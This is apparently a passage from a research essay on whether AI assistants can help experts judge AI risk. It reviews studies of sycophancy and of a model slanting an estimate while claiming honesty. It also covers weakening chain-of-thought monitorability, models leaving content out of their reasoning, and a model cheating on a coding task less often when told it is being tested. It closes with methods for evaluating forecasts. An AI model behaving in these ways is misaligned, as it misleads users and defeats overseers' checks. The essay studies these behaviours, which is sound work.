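Companies want people to enjoy using their assistants, which can conflict with making them accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites an experiment in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research showing that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

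Current models differ greatly in how easily a user can sway them. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, a wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models by over 40 points but did not detectably affect three Claude models. The questions in that experiment had right answers, which made sycophancy easy to spot.

Contested risks have no agreed correct answers to check a model against, so researchers need another way to measure sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses 4,950 prompts in which a user gives an opinion and invites agreement, and counts how often the model agrees. But a model may agree because it would have given that opinion anyway, so reversing the user's opinion and asking again is more informative. Suppose an assistant tells a sceptic that the chance of catastrophe is 4% and tells a worried user that it is 16%. The 12-point gap comes from the users and not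 from the evidence, even though nobody can say which figure is wrong.

Some adaptation is reasonable. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models may give way because they are uncertain, and anyone should be uncertain about AI risk. An assistant should change its estimate when an expert offers a good argument it had not considered. Making an assistant more stubborn does not necessarily make it more impartial, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a warning that suppressing sycophancy can impair this kind of updating.

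Developers may be able to reduce sycophancy more precisely by disabling specific parts of a model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a small set of components that carry the user's stated opinion into the answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But when a user only asked "Are you sure?", different components caused the model to abandon a correct answer, so a developer would have to address both sets.

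### Does it have aims of its own?

Betley and colleagues found that something like a moral preference can change a model's estimate. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many black spots all the world's living giraffes have in total. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million and to a bad cause if it was higher. The model first calculated 54 million. It then revised its assumptions and got 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was giving an honest estimate.

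A preference for good causes is very different from a plan to avoid being switched off, and Betley and colleagues do not assume that models pursue such values in other situations. None of these experiments shows a model slanting its advice about AI risk to protect itself. In Kauk's survey, 88% of the models' answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, which one would not expect from systems trying to reassure people. This is weak evidence against such bias, because much of the literature gives the same answer and a deceptive model could repeat it to seem honest.

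If a model had such an aim, the aim would be harder to detect than sycophancy. The model could give everyone the same slanted answer, so comparing answers across users would not reveal the slant.

### Can a user check the advice by reading the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour, but warned that such checks might not remain possible.

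The giraffe example shows both the value and the limits of reading a model's reasoning. A careful reader would notice the estimate shifting until it passed the threshold, but a reader who trusted the model's own description would conclude that it was unbiased. Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the reasoning, and Betley and colleagues found that the final answers tended to reveal even less.

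The written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. In the research behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

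*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, cites AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do this can presumably also form a view about AI risk without writing down what led to it.

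Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

OpenAI's view has become less reassuring during 2026. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this difficulty as a safeguard. By November, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

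Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and also in models they had not altered. But even fully honest reasoning would leave some bias undetected, because a model may not represent the bias in words. The difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI forecasts, for example, appears only when someone compares the two.

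### The hope that good advice comes in time

Forethought and others argue that AI advisers could make the world safer. Officials and company directors are starting to consult AI systems on all kinds of decisions. If those systems reasoned well and honestly, they could detect a dangerous development early and warn many decision-makers at once. One such development would be AI systems improving one another faster than people can control. Forethought also expects early progress to lead to more, because people with good reasoning tools are better at recognising which new tools to trust.

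Kauk's results give this hope limited support. Today's models do tell people that AI could be catastrophic, whichever company made them. But a model that mostly repeats published opinion can't give an early warning, since that requires noticing something before most experts have written about it. In Epoch's tests, models did worse on open-ended tasks involving judgement than on clearly defined ones such as coding.

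A correct warning may not be enough either. If one company's assistant advises caution and a rival's does not, the cautious company may fall behind while the danger remains.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Consulting models from several companies should help with a model's favouritism towards its maker. A user who asked both Claude and GPT models about the AI bubble might notice that only one changed its answer when the investment was in Anthropic. Comparing models would help much less with opinions they all learned from the same text. Kauk found that newer models differ less from one another than older ones do, and that models anyone can download gave much the same estimates as the rest. Different companies may also share an interest on some questions, such as whether governments should slow the whole industry down.

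Users should also be careful when comparing models. In Kauk's data, nearly half of the variation between single answers came from chance differences between the same model's repeated answers to the same question. Someone who asks two models once each could easily mistake such differences for a real disagreement.

If outsiders evaluated AI assistants for bias and published the results, users could choose a less biased one. Anthropic's recent reports on its Claude models describe them as generally honest and faithful in their reasoning, but Betley and colleagues found violations in the same models on most of the tasks they tested. Evaluators also need independent judges. Betley and colleagues used a Claude model to classify whether other models, including Claude models, had disclosed their bias. Having people check a sample of these judgements would guard against a judge model favouring models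 from its own family.

Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative, according to peralice, and cheating on a programming task differs from giving biased advice. Still, an evaluation of impartiality would be more convincing if its questions looked like ordinary requests.

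Another proposal is for assistants to return sources and questions instead of verdicts, so that experts weigh the evidence themselves without being anchored on the assistant's number. But choosing sources is also a judgement, and accurate facts can persuade people in either direction. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user considering leaving an interesting job for a duller one at another company asked for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude models emphasised interesting work more or less depending on which companies the user had named.

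An expert can at least repeat a request for sources with the company names swapped, or while claiming to hold the opposite view, and see which sources disappear. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the model's account of its own reasoning. It can't reveal a bias that is the same in every version, so someone who knows the literature would still need to look for sources missing from every list.

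## How can an assistant be tested on questions whose answers are not yet known?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so any test of an assistant for judging AI risk has to use a stand-in for accuracy.

### Forecasts that come due soon

The obvious substitute is to test an assistant's accuracy on questions that will be answered sooner. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction from AI, but the 169 participants also made forecasts about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The accuracy of the best and worst groups of participants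 differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance.

Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends will continue. An assistant should have to beat those rules too, because a tool that only taught people to extend a trend line would do well on questions like these.

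The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

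Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results gives about 65. The four outcomes would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depend on how fast language models improved. The experts also overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expect more change from technology in general.

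People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100, so nobody can use the results so far to decide whose estimate for 2100 to believe. The test is weak, though, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly.

Near-term questions are therefore more useful for ruling out an assistant than for showing that it works. A tool that makes experts worse at forecasting next year is unlikely to make them better at forecasting the end of the century, but a tool that improves their forecasts for next year may or may not improve their long-term ones.

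### Experiments that experts forecast in advance

Experiments can come closer to testing catastrophic risks than questions about benchmarks and oil prices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the common worry that AI will help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet.

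Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, give the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
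| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the work were furthest off, though with 17 virologists this could be a fluke.

The trial was too small to be decisive. Only four of the 77 people with AI finished, and five without it. That is compatible with a true success rate with AI of roughly 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was too high even allowing for luck. But the forecasts also implied that AI would roughly double the success rate, and the trial's results are consistent with that. The 95% confidence interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success about 1.4-fold, also with wide uncertainty. An experiment used in place of a known answer has to be large enough to settle the question that the experts disagree about. Its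 results also go out of date, and this trial tested models from mid-2025.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

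The estimates also moved much closer together. At first, the middle half had run from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters had seen both the experiment's results and one another's forecasts, and either could have caused this. It would be encouraging if the results had, but to find out, researchers would need to show some people only the results and others only the forecasts. The same problem would arise with an assistant that reported new evidence and other experts' opinions in one answer.

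The forecasters had also said how they would react to other results. If a repeat of the trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. Statements like this are a useful test because researchers can later check whether experts with an assistant change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

### Coherence

Checking whether someone's probabilities are consistent with each other doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI systems will run most companies by 2040, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 5% chance that both will happen. The first two answers imply a 2% chance of both, so at least one of the three is wrong.

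*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that AI forecasters with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, and that checks involving conditional probabilities, like this one, were among the best predictors of those scores. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) cite evidence that people's forecasts also tend to be more accurate when they are more coherent, and present a questionnaire they developed to measure people's coherence.

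Coherence is a reasonable way to pick good forecasters but a poor way to grade a tool. An unaided expert with coherent probabilities has probably thought carefully, but an assistant can make an expert's probabilities coherent by correcting the arithmetic, even if the expert hasn't thought at all. Mandel and colleagues showed with the tribe puzzle that this correction can improve accuracy by itself, but the coherence score would improve whether or not accuracy did.

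### Grades for reasoning

Graders could instead judge the reasons experts give, as US agencies do with ODNI's analytic standards (directive ICD 203). Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that such grades help only if graders agree with one another, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgements.

They tested the first two conditions. In one experiment, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports, with three students grading each. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In another, 36 different students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on grades for a practice report. Agreement then reached 0.61, and their grades came closer to those of experienced evaluators.

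The training probably helped, because agreement rose even though the researchers had chosen the 13 reports that graders had agreed on least in the first experiment. But the margins of error are very wide, and even trained graders still disagreed about how well a report described its sources and whether its argument was logical.

Marcoci and colleagues left the link between good reasoning and accuracy for a later study. Until somebody establishes that link, reasoning grades are most useful as a warning sign. If an assistant raises experts' grades but not their accuracy, readers will trust the experts more without good reason.

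### Predicting what other experts will say

Paying people for accurate forecasts makes them try harder, but this fails for forecasts of catastrophes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that nobody would collect a reward after a catastrophe, so an expert paid for accuracy has no reason to report anything but a low risk.

Reciprocal scoring can be used before the answer is known because it rewards people for predicting the median answer of a separate group of good forecasters. If everyone expects that group to work honestly, the best guide to its answer is one's own best estimate of the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports a test with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group could win a prize for being close to the truth, a second for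 being close to superforecasters' forecasts, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for being close to the truth.

Lehmann observes that the participants knew the superforecasters were good, so they had reason to treat the superforecasters' answers as the truth. Experts on AI risk do not trust one another in this way. The method also gives people no reason to use what only they know, because the other group won't have considered it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will find most facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for a document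 somebody might come across, but less well for an unusual judgement that turns out to be right.

People can also cheat. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, players paid for matching one another's reports soon learned to coordinate on false ones, and were less truthful than players paid a flat fee. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend them for policy yet. Some results are more hopeful. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which a related method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring against the truth did. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used people's answers to estimate who was most skilled, without knowing any outcomes. Giving those people more weight made the combined forecasts more accurate across 14 datasets.

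However, the method has a serious flaw when used to test an assistant. Language models are trained on what experts have published, so they can help someone predict experts' opinions without bringing them closer to the truth. If both groups used the same assistant and copied its answer, they would get perfect scores. The group whose answers are being predicted must therefore work without it.

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. The LEAP panel's researchers first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress had been rapid. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to report it even if it doesn't:

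Expected share of the panel: 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

The expert should answer 26%, not 20%. The researchers corrected their report after readers pointed this out, and defended the question because they can score it in 2030. But at least one forecaster admitted misreading it, so it is hard to know what the 23% means. A trial should ask experts separately for their own probability and for their prediction of the panel's answer.

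### Asking for more than a probability

A single probability can hide how much an expert doesn't know, as in the example of the die with unseen sides. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, therefore wants policymakers to also ask experts how certain they are that an event will happen and how certain they are that it won't. Whatever remains out of 100% is ignorance. "Belief" is the certainty that the event will happen, and "plausibility" is belief plus ignorance.

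Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could have had the same Belief, although their probabilities were 250 times apart:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The probability is the first column divided by the sum of the first two. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants. If they were right, the groups would disagree only about the case against catastrophe, so an assistant should look for evidence on that.

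The extra questions take little effort, but the answers are hard to use as a measure of success. Lohn's two imaginary experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn, whose aim is clearer communication, accepts that the rules for combining experts can give strange results, and that people may be no more accurate with these quantities than with probabilities. There is also no simple way to check a claim of ignorance against what happens. An expert who reports less ignorance after an hour with an assistant may have learned something, or may just feel better informed.

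### A trial that could count against the tool

None of these stand-ins is good enough alone, but a trial could use near-term accuracy as its main test and the others to look for side effects. It would randomly assign experts on AI to four groups:

- **No aid.** Experts use whatever they normally read, but no AI.
- **Checklist.** One printed page tells them to find a comparison class, write down the best evidence against their view and check that their probabilities fit together.
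- **Assistant.** A current model takes them through the same steps and searches for evidence.
- **Assistant with planted errors.** The same tool gives faulty help on a quarter of the questions, chosen at random for each expert. It might use a misleading comparison class, misreport a result or leave out the main opposing study.

All participants would have the same amount of time. The organisers would warn them that any tool may make mistakes, and afterwards tell them which mistakes were deliberate.

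Each expert would answer 60 questions about AI. Twenty would be about experiments already under way, with results due within weeks. Another 20 would have answers within six months, and the last 20 within two years. The main outcome would be each expert's average Brier score. The main comparison would be between the assistant and the checklist, because doing better than experts with no aid would not show that the AI was necessary.

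A standard formula gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For d = 0.3, this is about 174 people per group. The organisers could reduce it by testing everyone's forecasting skill beforehand and adjusting for it. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, reports that a short test predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance. Removing 60% of the variation would reduce each group to 0.4 × 174, or about 70 people. Allowing for dropouts, the trial would need about 320 experts, roughly as many as the LEAP panel has. This may be optimistic, because experts probably differ less in skill than the people who took the test. If the test predicted only 30% of the variation, each group would need 122 people. A gain of 0.3 is also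 fairly large. In Karger and colleagues' trial, the chance of a prize for accuracy improved average scores by 0.18.

The organisers should publish in advance which results would count against the assistant:

- Its users are no more accurate than the checklist group, and the margin of error rules out a gain of 0.3.
- Its users are individually more accurate, but the average of their forecasts is worse than the average of the unaided group's.
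- Its users do worse than the assistant's own forecasts, which the organisers would record separately. The tool might still be useful, but not as an aid to experts.
- Its users' estimates of catastrophe by 2100, which everyone gives before and after, move towards the assistant's own figure without any gain in accuracy on the 60 questions.

The precision of the comparison between group averages depends more on the number of questions than on the number of experts, so 60 questions would give only a rough answer.

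The planted errors would show how reliable an assistant has to be. Suppose sound help lowers an expert's Brier score by 0.02 and faulty help raises it by 0.06. If a share f of the help is faulty, the gains and losses cancel when:

(1 − f) × 0.02 = f × 0.06, so f = 25%

An assistant that made errors more often than that would do more harm than good. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true limit could be lower.

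The three sets of questions would also give some evidence about whether the assistant helps with longer-range forecasts. If it helped with results due in weeks but not with events two years away, there would be little reason to expect it to help with forecasts for 2100. An equal benefit across all three sets would be more encouraging, but would fall far short of showing that the assistant helps with forecasts that distant.
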